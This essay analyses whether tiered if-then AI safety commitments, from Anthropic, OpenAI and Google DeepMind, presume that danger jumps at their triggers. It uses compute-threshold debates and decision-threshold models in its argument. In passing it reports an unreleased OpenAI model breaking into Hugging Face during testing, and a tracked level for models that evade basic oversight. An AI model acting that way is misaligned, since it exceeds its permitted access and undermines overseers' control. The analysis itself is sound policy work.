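# Do if-then AI safety commitments assume that danger comes in steps?

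## If-then commitments and how their tiers work

An if-then commitment is an AI developer's promise that if one of its models has a specified dangerous capability, the developer will either have specified safeguards in place or hold the model back. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three leading developers, each publish a policy based on such commitments. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, counted twelve developers with published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list that predates the 2026 revisions. The policies began as voluntary documents, but lawmakers have since borrowed from them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

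The capability named in the "if" half of a commitment is the trigger. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a limit on who may use the model, or protection against theft. Most developers name several triggers and require stronger safeguards at the higher ones. A tier is the range of capability between one trigger and the next. The required safeguards stay the same within a tier, even though some models in it are more capable than others. The requirements therefore rise in steps, but critics object that the danger may rise gradually.

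### One commitment from start to finish

In 2024, Holden Karnofsky wrote a primer on if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. He had worked on the idea with METR in 2023. Most of the primer follows a single example, a model that can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Someone with the right training could make certain weapons on a fairly modest budget, but few people have that training, and very few of those want to use it that way. A model that could coach a novice through the work, looking at photographs of the project and diagnosing what had gone wrong, would give any determined user the expert help they lacked. Karnofsky thought the best models of 2024 probably could not do this.

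He sets the trigger, which he calls a "tripwire", at the point where the model's advice would give a malicious user a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. His footnotes describe this user as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in the subject. They define a substantial chance as, for instance, more than 10 percent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offers Covid-19, with 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one point of reference.

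To find out whether a model had reached this point, a developer would ideally give a group of such people basic equipment and the model, tell them to build and release the weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism. They can also have a human expert stand in for the model over chat, find out which steps an adviser helps with most, and turn the transcripts into questions for a real model. The cheapest test is to ask the model exam questions in chemistry and biology, and Karnofsky reports that most testing in 2024 was of this kind.

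The cheap tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, while a model that does well might be one or might just be good at exams. The tests can also underestimate or overestimate a model. Testers who prompt it clumsily can miss a capability that a more skilled user would find, and a model that saw similar questions in training can look more capable than it is. Karnofsky therefore suggests a safety buffer, a margin between the level at which the developer acts and the level it is worried about.

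If the tests show that the model has reached the trigger, the developer may offer it to the public only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Blocking dangerous requests achieves little without this second protection, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. To check the block, the developer can use a red team, a group of testers who try to get past it and approve it only if they fail.

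If the developer cannot meet these conditions, it should not deploy or even store the model until it can. A finished model can be stolen, so Karnofsky concludes that the developer would probably have to pause further development at the first warning signs, before it had the model. He also allows for an escape clause in early voluntary commitments that lets the developer stop complying if a rival that has made no such commitment is close to building more capable models.

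The scheme can appeal to people who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive. Someone who expects it next year can expect safeguards next year, while someone who thinks it will never arrive can expect developers to do little more than testing. Karnofsky thinks the scheme suits harms that a developer can prevent in advance, but is a poor fit for harms that build up over many small incidents, where noticing and reacting may work better.

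### Where the tiers came from

Karnofsky's example has a single trigger. The practice of using a series of triggers came from laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. The US government's biosafety levels run from 1, for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, to 4, for agents such as Ebola virus, and each level adds containment to the one below. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, described its AI Safety Levels as "modeled loosely" on the biosafety levels (quoted by Karnofsky). Each AI Safety Level called for stricter measures than the one below. According to GovAI, Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

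The biosafety analogy is weak in one respect. A biosafety officer mostly deals with known organisms and can look up the recommended level for each, whereas an AI developer has to test each new model to work out which tier it belongs in.

Anthropic loosened the scheme in stages, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). At first an AI Safety Level was both a class of models and a set of safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the term for the safeguards alone and listed the triggers separately, so that a model with one dangerous capability would need only the safeguards for that capability. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level one level ahead, saying that its triggers "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This phrase refers to grouping different capabilities. A model may become good at automating research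 well before or well after it becomes good at weapons advice, so there is no reason to bundle the two into one level. The risk from weapons advice alone could still jump at some point. In a February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic stopped defining safety levels for future models, and it now uses the term only for safeguards it already has.

### The triggers in 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. The table compares it with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

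| Developer | Triggers | Chemical and biological weapons | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Four: known kinds of chemical or biological weapon; novel kinds; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Known: significant help to people with basic technical training. Novel: a substitute for scarce world-class specialists | Promises to delay highly capable models only in set cases, such as a clear lead over rivals |
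| OpenAI, version 2 | High and Critical levels in each of three areas: biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High: meaningful help to novices with known threats. Critical: help to an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat, or the full production cycle without human intervention | High: no deployment. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
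| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Five critical capability levels and two lower "tracked" levels | Critical: help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale. Tracked: help to the same actors, with significant but not severe harm | No general release until an internal review finds the remaining risk acceptable |

The table makes Anthropic's "then" column look somewhat stronger than it is. For each trigger, the company now lists its own plans beside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and it writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. For help with known weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its current safeguards. It recommends that any frontier developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

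On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework listed in the table, because the text, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the decision to two events. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, and the company had concluded that its coming model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level, still using the existing framework. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from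 there to the public. The rewritten framework does not appear to have come out by then, so version 2 is the best available statement of OpenAI's triggers.

Google DeepMind added lower levels in April 2026. These tracked levels include one for weapons and one for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches the latter when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found that version 3.1 was still the newest edition on 23 September. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, assesses the critical and tracked levels of weapons risk separately.

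The developers' wording gives mixed evidence on whether they think danger jumps at their thresholds. OpenAI defines High capabilities as those that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical ones as those that bring a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector" without ready precedent. The Critical definition sounds like a claim that danger rises in a step. So does Anthropic's explanation of its trigger for automated research, which is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", the point at which AI systems greatly speed up the making of better AI systems. Anthropic counts this trigger as met if its models could replace its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles to two years' worth in one year and automation is a plausible cause. But it admits that the onset has proved hard to pin down,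 and suggests that earlier triggers with lighter requirements might be sensible.

Google's two weapons levels concern the same attackers and the same kind of help. They differ in the amount of harm, so the line between them marks a point on a scale. OpenAI once had four levels, but in 2025 it removed "low" and "medium" because they played no part in its decisions. It kept the levels at which it would act, whereas a developer that wanted only to describe the danger might have kept all four.

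### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Company documents call a trigger a capability threshold because it is defined by what a model can do, whereas a risk threshold sets how much harm, at what probability, is too much. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compare the two in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). In their example, a risk threshold might be that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because they limit risk directly, but harder to evaluate reliably. They advise defining risk thresholds first, using them to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

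A small calculation shows where the difficulty lies. Write the expected number of successful attacks a year that a model adds as

A = N × p × (1 − s)

where N is the number of people who would try to use the model for an attack in a given year, p is the chance of success that its full help would add for each of them, and s is the share of attempts that the safeguards stop. A risk threshold puts a ceiling on A, for attacks of a stated severity. Karnofsky's trigger is close to a statement about p.

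In an invented example with five would-be attackers a year, a p of 10 percent and no safeguards, the model adds one attack every two years. Safeguards that stop 99 attempts in 100 reduce that to one every two hundred years. But if there are fifty would-be attackers, it is one every twenty years, and a developer has no good way to find out which number is right. The value of s is also hard to know, because it depends on tricks that attackers have not yet invented. The developer can get some evidence on p before release, from laboratory studies and tests of its own model. So it bases its promise on what the model can do, and hopes that the trigger is near the point where A would become intolerable.

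That correspondence can change even if the model doesn't. Karnofsky points out that the weapons risk also depends on society's defences. For instance, tight enough control over synthetic DNA might make some weapons infeasible to produce even with expert advice. The same advice would then give a much lower p, and a trigger defined by the quality of the advice would be too strict. Developers allow for some changes of this sort. Google may consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add less risk. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its requirements if a rival releases such a model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

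In 2024 sixteen companies promised governments that they would set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". The three developers in the table instead wrote mostly lists of capabilities, with only parts of a risk threshold. OpenAI specifies the severity as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It gives no probability and requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Google asks for an "acceptable" level of remaining risk. Outsiders can argue about whether a model has reached one of these triggers, but they have little basis for judging whether the trigger is set at the right level.

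The critics' objection can be stated precisely using a graph with capability on the horizontal axis. One line shows the safeguards a policy requires, and it rises in steps because the developer chose that shape. A second line shows the risk that a model at each level of capability would pose without new safeguards, and the developer can't choose its shape. A jump in this second line is a danger step. If the line rises without jumps, however steeply, the risk is smooth.

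The dispute is about whether danger rises in steps as AI capability grows, and whether a developer who adopts a policy with steps must believe that it does. A sudden catastrophe would not prove that danger rises in steps. An engineered pandemic would begin on a particular day, but its probability might have risen gradually with every small gain in capability. A large leap in capability from one model to its successor would not prove it either, because the successor may just be much further along a smooth curve.

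## The objection that tiers treat a gradual risk as a series of steps

Written out as an argument, the objection has three premises.

1. Under an if-then commitment, the required safeguards change only at named levels of capability.
2. This makes sense only if the risk jumps at those levels.
3. The risk rises continuously, without jumps.

Therefore the tiers are unjustified.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone defending tiers has to reject one of them. Premise 1 fits OpenAI's High and Critical levels well. It fits Anthropic's latest policy less well, because some of that policy's demands grow within a tier. For AI systems that could sabotage their developer's work, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that catastrophic sabotage will not happen. It expects this argument to be simple at first and to rest mostly on what the model cannot do. As the risk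 becomes harder to rule out, it expects developers to add monitoring, code review and evidence about how the model tends to behave. Most commitments still work as premise 1 describes, so the dispute is mainly about the other two premises.

### Three complaints in one

Someone who objects that a policy treats a gradual risk as a series of steps could be making any of three complaints, each of which requires different evidence.

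The presupposition complaint is that adopting tiers logically commits a developer to believing that danger jumps at the triggers, so if danger doesn't jump there, the policy rests on a mistake. This complaint requires premise 2 in its strongest form, and one episode at Anthropic counts against that premise. The company's first policy had a trigger for autonomous replication, meaning roughly that a model can copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Anthropic later decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not call for stronger safeguards, so in October 2024 it turned the trigger into a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing but doesn't automatically strengthen safeguards. It explained that the original trigger had been "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it worked out what the threats were. So at least one developer has adopted a trigger without claiming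 to have found a jump in danger.

The reassurance complaint is that the public, lawmakers and perhaps the developer's own staff may take any model below the trigger to be safe, whatever the developer believes. Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University has a related worry about Anthropic's first policy, which left its highest levels undefined. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024), she warns that open-ended levels could make developers complacent and create a false sense that safeguards can always keep up with capabilities. She adds that several models could each be below the trigger and still pose a catastrophic risk together, for instance if an attacker combined them. A reader who took "below the trigger" to mean "safe" would then be wrong even if the developer had put every model in the right tier.

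The misallocation complaint is that tiers protect too little just below the line and too much just above it. The effect can be large under the formula for added attacks, A = N × p × (1 − s). The example below again assumes the invented five would-be attackers a year and safeguards that stop 99 attempts in 100, with the trigger at a p of 10 percent. A model with a p of 9.9 percent is released without these safeguards and adds about one attack every two years, while a model with a p of 10.1 percent gets them and adds about one every two hundred years. The weaker model therefore adds nearly a hundred times as much risk as the stronger one.

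The danger hardly differs between these two models, so almost all of the gap comes from the policy. On a graph, the remaining risk would climb through each tier and drop sharply at each trigger, while the burden of the safeguards would jump. The developer of the slightly stronger model has to pay for the whole package, and biologists with harmless questions have to put up with its filters, for a danger that is almost the same as before. Tiers have this drawback whether or not premise 2 is true, but a developer could accept it if the alternatives were worse.

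### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

A similar dispute had already arisen over laws that set thresholds based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose a systemic risk.

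Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, criticized both lines in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). She found no good evidence that either number marks an "inflection point" at which a model's risk changes, and noted that neither government had explained its choice. At the time, no deployed model had reached the American line and only a handful had reached the European one. She inferred that both lines rest on a belief that future amounts of compute will bring new and unforeseen risks.

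Hooker's most telling example is the US order's separate, lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded it by a factor of six, and many others were within a factor of ten of it. She saw no sign that these models were much riskier than earlier ones, so it was unclear whether the threshold marked the point where risk rises sharply, if that was what the drafters intended.

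This comes close to the objection against tiers, and Hooker says that the scaling policies of Anthropic and OpenAI share the assumption that scale drives risk. But she spends most of her essay on a different complaint, that compute is a poor measure of risk and is getting worse. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model) rose from about 39 percent to about 77 percent in two years. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with less than a twentieth of its parameters. Developers can also improve a model by using better data, training it further, or letting it do more computation before it answers, and much of this adds little or nothing to the count of training operations.

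Hooker accepts fixed limits for diagnosing diabetes, for deciding which newborns need extra care, and for drivers' speed and blood alcohol. She says these quantities follow stable distributions, often close to a bell curve, so a limit chosen today will still make sense in ten years. Stability does seem important, but the bell curve can't be what matters, since most drivers have no alcohol in their blood. Danger plainly doesn't jump at the legal limit for speed or alcohol, and she doesn't claim that it does. Her alternative for AI also uses a cutoff. Governments would rank models each year on an index of several measures and give extra scrutiny to the top 5 or 10 percent.

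*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), Cohere's policy primer based on her essay, goes further. It approves of thresholds for low birth weight and for the risk of aircraft hitting obstacles near airports, because the measure has a "direct or linear" relationship with the harm. A linear relationship has no jumps, so Cohere comes close to saying that a fixed line works well where risk rises smoothly and predictably, which is the opposite of premise 2. Cohere does raise a form of the misallocation complaint, that regulators might concentrate on models above the line that are no riskier than models below it. But it blames this on the weak link between compute and risk, and would presumably be happier with a measure that tracked risk well.

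Heim and Koessler (2024), two researchers at GovAI, respond to Hooker by name in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They concede that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean more risk, but each link is loose. They conclude that compute should serve only as an "initial filter". A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would then determine which safeguards it needs. Their general rule is that the cruder the measure, the lighter the duties that should depend on it.

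Compute has several advantages for this job. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and the company that supplies the computers can check the figure. It also tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million in computing and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million. They compare a compute threshold with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Lawmakers can use that number without believing that a platform becomes dangerous at exactly 45 million users. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, likewise calls compute thresholds "at best" an initial filter in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), since they can miss small dangerous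 models and overload testers with large harmless ones.

This is a good defence of compute thresholds, but it does little to defend if-then commitments. In Heim and Koessler's scheme, capability thresholds decide which safeguards a developer must have, and those are the triggers the objection is about. A critic could therefore accept everything Heim and Koessler say about compute and still object to the capability thresholds. Mistakes in capability thresholds are also more serious, because one set too high lets a dangerous model be released without the safeguards it needs, while a compute threshold that wrongly catches a model only leads to some unnecessary testing.

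Compute has since become harder to defend even as a filter. *Inference scaling*, which means using more computing power on each answer, can make a model trained below the threshold as powerful as one above it, according to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). More models also cross a fixed threshold every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶.

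Those projections also bear on the misallocation complaint, which matters most when many models are close to a line. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence of compute thresholds published by the news outlet Transformer, observed that frontier models tend to arrive in "waves" of similar capability. It therefore suggested a line in the gap between two generations, above the compute of GPT-4 and below that expected for GPT-5. As long as such gaps exist, few models will end up just under a line, but the gaps seem likely to fill because dozens of developers are releasing models on different schedules.

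### Who makes the objection directly

Few critics of the companies' policies state the objection outright. Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, surveyed the published criticism in early 2025 in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025). He sorts it into complaints that the policies are too vague, too narrow and too hard for outsiders to verify. Some of the critics he cites want more risk levels, which would make the steps smaller, but none of his categories is an objection to having steps. He proposes that standards bodies draw up a shared list of "precursory capabilities", the component skills that make up a dangerous capability, for developers to use in place of today's loosely worded levels. This would give developers a finer scale, though presumably still one with marked points.

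Other critics point to faults that a developer could fix while keeping its tiers. A forum post, *responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, objects that the policies are voluntary and that nobody can show them to be sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of zero on whether it states in numbers how much risk the developer would tolerate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) objects that capability is a stand-in for risk and leaves out factors such as who the attackers are.

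Kasirzadeh comes closest to making the objection. She treats Anthropic's first policy as a measuring instrument that uses test results and other evidence to assign a model to one of a few levels. The level is then "an ordinal representation of the underlying catastrophic risk". An ordinal scale ranks things without measuring the distance between them. A model at level 3 is riskier than one at level 2, but the levels don't show by how much, and two models at level 2 may differ a great deal. These limits provide most of the support that the misallocation complaint needs. Kasirzadeh reads the policy as assuming that the potential for catastrophe grows "proportionally" with capability, which is a smooth relationship, and she does not accuse Anthropic of believing that risk jumps. She would keep the levels and put a wider safety buffer below the higher ones.

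Anthropic's remark about "discrete levels" in March 2025 was about grouping different capabilities, though it can be read as agreement with the objection. The same revision added steps by separating the company's triggers for automated AI research into two levels, one for models that can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher and another for a dramatic acceleration of progress.

Anthropic conceded more in a less familiar passage from October 2024. Reviewing its first year under the policy, it admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer the policy called for. It judged the danger to be minimal "at present, where capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale". Anthropic relied on something like premise 3 to excuse a gap in its testing while keeping its tiers, and apparently saw no conflict in doing so. It added that quantitative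 predictions might become necessary later, which suggests it was not sure that improvements would stay smooth.

### Whether the risk really is gradual

Nobody can observe the risk of a rare catastrophe directly, so most of the evidence for premise 3 is about capability. The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scores 167. Epoch found that the best score rose faster after April 2024 than before, which is a change in slope rather than a jump. In a September 2026 note, Epoch put the rise since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

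This supports premise 3 less than it seems to, because an index that averages many skills would hide a sudden gain in one dangerous skill. Hooker cites research in which coding ability improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities improved erratically. So premise 3 may hold for only some capabilities.

Some sudden gains also come from how performance is measured. Heim and Koessler note that people often care about all-or-nothing results, such as getting a mathematical answer exactly right or driving without a crash. A model can get steadily better at the parts of such a task while its score on the whole task stays near zero, and then the score rises sharply. Heim and Koessler also write that the relationship between capability and risk is not "smooth", by which they mean that risk also depends on things outside the model. Those things can move the whole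 risk curve up or down without putting a step in it.

How much warning a test gives can depend on what it measures. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated attack on a computer network that takes 32 steps to complete. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model from Anthropic, finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10. Someone counting only completed attacks would have had much less warning than someone counting steps, who would have seen that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway.

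A simple calculation illustrates how such a pattern can arise. Suppose a task has 32 steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability r. The chance of completing the task is then r³².

| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 3% |
| 95% | about 19% |
| 98% | about 52% |
| 99% | about 72% |

This curve has no jumps, but it becomes very steep. Going from 90 to 91 percent reliability adds only about one and a half percentage points to the chance of success, while going from 98 to 99 percent adds about twenty. By the same calculation, 3 successes in 10 imply a reliability of about 96 percent per step, and 6 in 10 imply about 98 percent. If an attempt ended at its first failed step, an average of 16 steps would correspond to about 95 percent. Three results that look far apart could therefore come from quite small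 differences in reliability.

The calculation simplifies the real attack, whose steps are unlikely to be equally hard. A model may also be able to retry a failed step, or may get stuck at the same place every time. With only ten attempts for each version, the difference between 3 and 6 successes could easily be luck. But the calculation still shows that a risk that rises smoothly can also rise steeply. Making a biological weapon also takes many steps, so the attacker's chance of success, p in the formula for added attacks, could stay very low through several generations of models and then rise quickly.

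The objection assumes that danger either jumps or rises gradually, and most people probably picture a gradual rise as a slow one. The misallocation complaint is strongest when the rise is slow, because even models some distance apart on either side of a trigger then pose much the same danger. The complaint is much weaker when the rise is steep. Two models with reliabilities of 95 and 99 percent pose different levels of danger, so a policy has good reason to treat them very differently, even though the danger rises without a jump between them.

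Automated AI research may also involve a real step in danger. Suppose that each improvement AI systems make to AI leads, on average, to k further improvements of the same size. When k is below 1, one improvement leads to 1/(1 − k) in total, counting itself, which is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. When k reaches 1, progress continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of chips, much as a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself once there is enough fuel. Nobody knows whether AI research works like this, or whether each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If improvements do sustain themselves in this way, premise 3 is false for the capability that Anthropic describes in terms of an "onset".

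Premise 3 is plausible for cyberattacks and weapons advice, and a defender of tiers would be unwise to rely on its being false. But the presupposition complaint depends mainly on premise 2, which none of these critics argues for and which still has to be tested. Hooker and Cohere accept fixed limits on hazards that rise gradually, and *CENTRY* (2026), a mathematical framework for regulating AI, assigns tiers of intervention to a risk rating that runs continuously from 0 to 1.

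## A threshold for acting is not a threshold in the danger

It can make sense to change safeguards at named levels even if the risk doesn't jump there, so premise 2 of the objection is false. For example, a patient's chance of having a disease can be anything from 0 to 100 percent, but the doctor either prescribes a drug or doesn't. As the chance rises, prescribing must at some point become the better choice, even though nothing special has to happen in the patient's body at that point.

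### The treatment threshold in medicine

Suppose that a drug does B units of good to a patient who has the disease and C units of harm, through side effects, to one who doesn't. If the chance of disease is p, the doctor should prescribe the drug when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p being greater than C / (B + C). With B at 9 and C at 1, this decision threshold is 10 percent. Patients at 9 percent and 11 percent are in almost the same danger, yet the doctor should treat only the second. If a new version of the drug had half the side effects, the threshold would fall to about 5 percent, although the disease would be just as dangerous as before.

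The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published this single threshold in 1975. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they added a third option, ordering a test first, and derived two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test and act on the result in between.

In the same invented example, suppose that the test detects 90 percent of cases, wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy patients, and carries a risk worth 0.1 units of harm. Testing is then better than doing nothing once p passes about 2 percent, and treating at once is better than testing once p passes about 44 percent. The disease is the same as before, and there is a second threshold only because the doctor has a third option. Anthropic's "checkpoint" for autonomous replication works like the lower threshold, because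 it leads to more testing rather than to stronger safeguards.

### Two tiers from a curve without a step

An AI developer can make the same kind of comparison. Let R(c) be the loss, in dollars a year, that society should expect from a model of capability c without new safeguards. In terms of the earlier formula, this is the number of added attacks multiplied by the average damage of each. A safeguard removes a share e of the loss and costs K a year, including the trouble it causes honest users. The total cost is R(c) without the safeguard and (1 − e) × R(c) + K with it, so the safeguard is worthwhile once

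e × R(c) ≥ K

The decision threshold is therefore the capability at which the risk reaches K / e. The risk has to rise to this value at some point, but it can do so gradually.

Suppose that the expected loss is 10 million dollars a year multiplied by 2^c, and that c rises steadily by one a year. The loss then grows smoothly, doubling every year. The developer can choose between two packages of safeguards. Package A costs 40 million dollars a year and halves the loss, while package B costs 300 million dollars a year and removes 90 percent of it. The table shows the remaining loss plus the cost of the package, in millions of dollars a year.

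| Capability c | No package | Package A | Package B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 304 |
| 3 | 80 | 80 | 308 |
| 4 | 160 | 120 | 316 |
| 5 | 320 | 200 | 332 |
| 6 | 640 | 360 | 364 |
| 7 | 1,280 | 680 | 428 |

A becomes worthwhile at c = 3, where half the loss equals A's cost. If A did not exist, B would be worthwhile from about c = 5. But the developer already has A by then, so the comparison depends on what B adds. B removes a further 40 percent of the loss for a further 260 million dollars, so it becomes the better choice once the loss reaches 650 million, at about c = 6. The cheapest policy therefore has two tiers, with triggers at 3 and about 6 and the same safeguards at every level in between, even though the curve has no step in it.

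This policy also produces the pattern behind the misallocation complaint. The remaining loss is 325 million dollars a year just before the switch to B and 65 million just after it, so a slightly weaker model leaves society with five times as much risk as a slightly stronger one. But if A and B are the only packages, the developer can't do better by evening out the risk, because giving the weaker model package B would cost more than the harm it prevented. The fault, if there is one, is that nobody has built a package between A and B. One that cost 120 million dollars and removed 75 percent of the loss would replace A at c = 5 and give way to B at about c = 6.9. The developer would then have three triggers, and the drops in risk would be smaller.

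Some people will not want to weigh deaths against the cost of a filter, but tiers appear without that trade-off too. If the developer instead caps the remaining loss at 100 million dollars a year, it needs package A from about c = 3.3 and package B from about c = 4.3. From about c = 6.6 neither package is enough, so it must hold the model back. Koessler and colleagues also recommend starting from a limit on risk, and they report that US nuclear regulators already use risk thresholds to decide which safety measures are adequate.

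So premise 2 is false, and the presupposition complaint fails with it. A policy with two triggers is evidence that its author had a few distinct responses to choose from, but it is very little evidence about whether the risk rises in steps. This does not show that any particular trigger is in the right place. To show that, a developer would need decent estimates of R, e and K, and it has only rough ones.

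### Safeguards that come in degrees

The reply works because the developer has only a few packages. It is much weaker for a safeguard that the developer can set at any strength. Let s be the strength, meaning the share of the loss that the safeguard removes, and let the safeguard cost ½ks² a year. The first bit of protection is then cheap and each further bit costs more than the last. A filter might behave like this if it could stop obvious weapons requests at little cost, but had to block more and more harmless chemistry questions to catch the rest. The total cost is

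(1 − s) × R + ½ks²

Raising the strength a little saves R and costs ks per unit of s, so the developer should keep raising it until the two are equal, at s = R/k, or until the safeguard is at its maximum. The best strength therefore rises in proportion to the risk until it reaches that maximum, and the tiers disappear. With k at 400 million dollars and the same loss curve as before, the best strength is 10 percent at c = 2, 20 percent at c = 3, 40 percent at c = 4 and 80 percent at c = 5. A developer that left such a safeguard off until some trigger and then turned it fully on would protect too little before the trigger and too much after it, which is the misallocation complaint.

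How much this matters depends on how coarse the steps are, and a handful of settings gives most of the benefit of continuous adjustment. If the developer uses strength s when the best strength is s*, it wastes ½k(s − s*)² a year. With fixed settings at 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent, it is always within 10 points of the best strength as long as the best strength is no higher than 90 percent, so it wastes at most 2 million dollars a year. If its only settings are off and 80 percent, it can be 40 points away and waste 32 million a year.

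Some real safeguards are all-or-nothing, while others can be applied gradually. A developer either publishes a model's weights or doesn't. Koessler and colleagues think that much of the risk could come from a small number of "go/no-go" decisions like this, such as whether to start a large training run or deploy a model. But a developer that releases a model through its own servers can expand access gradually, starting with a hundred trusted testers and then admitting more.

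Protection of the weights against theft mostly improves in large steps. A thief will look for the weakest point, so a company that has secured four of five ways in may have gained little protection until it secures the fifth. It may also need new hardware and different rules for staff, which it can't sensibly introduce a few percent at a time.

Classifiers, the filters that flag dangerous requests, are easier to adjust. A typical classifier scores each request, and the developer chooses the score at which to block it. The developer can also adjust access limits and monitoring by changing how many people may use a capability, how much they may use it, and what share of their conversations a human reviews.

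Even adjustable safeguards usually have a lumpy part, because someone has to build the classifier and keep a team to run it. Suppose this costs 32 million dollars a year regardless of the setting. Before that fixed cost, the best setting saves R²/2k, which is 32 million dollars at c = 4. Below c = 4, the developer should not have the classifier at all. At c = 4, it should switch the classifier on at 40 percent strength, then raise the strength as capability grows. So for many safeguards the best policy is probably a step followed by a slope. Anthropic's recommendation on sabotage has roughly this shape, since it calls for a stronger case for safety as the risk becomes harder to rule out. A policy that fixes one classifier setting for a whole tier does not, and the fact that some other safeguards are lumpy does not justify that setting.

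### What a misplaced trigger costs

No developer will find exactly when a safeguard becomes worthwhile. In the example with two packages, a small error in timing costs little. The table compares, in millions of dollars, adopting package A at the wrong time with adopting it at c = 3.

| Size of the error | Cost of adopting A too early | Cost of adopting A too late |
|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 3.1 | 3.9 |
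| One year | 11.1 | 17.7 |
| Two years | 36.7 | 93.1 |

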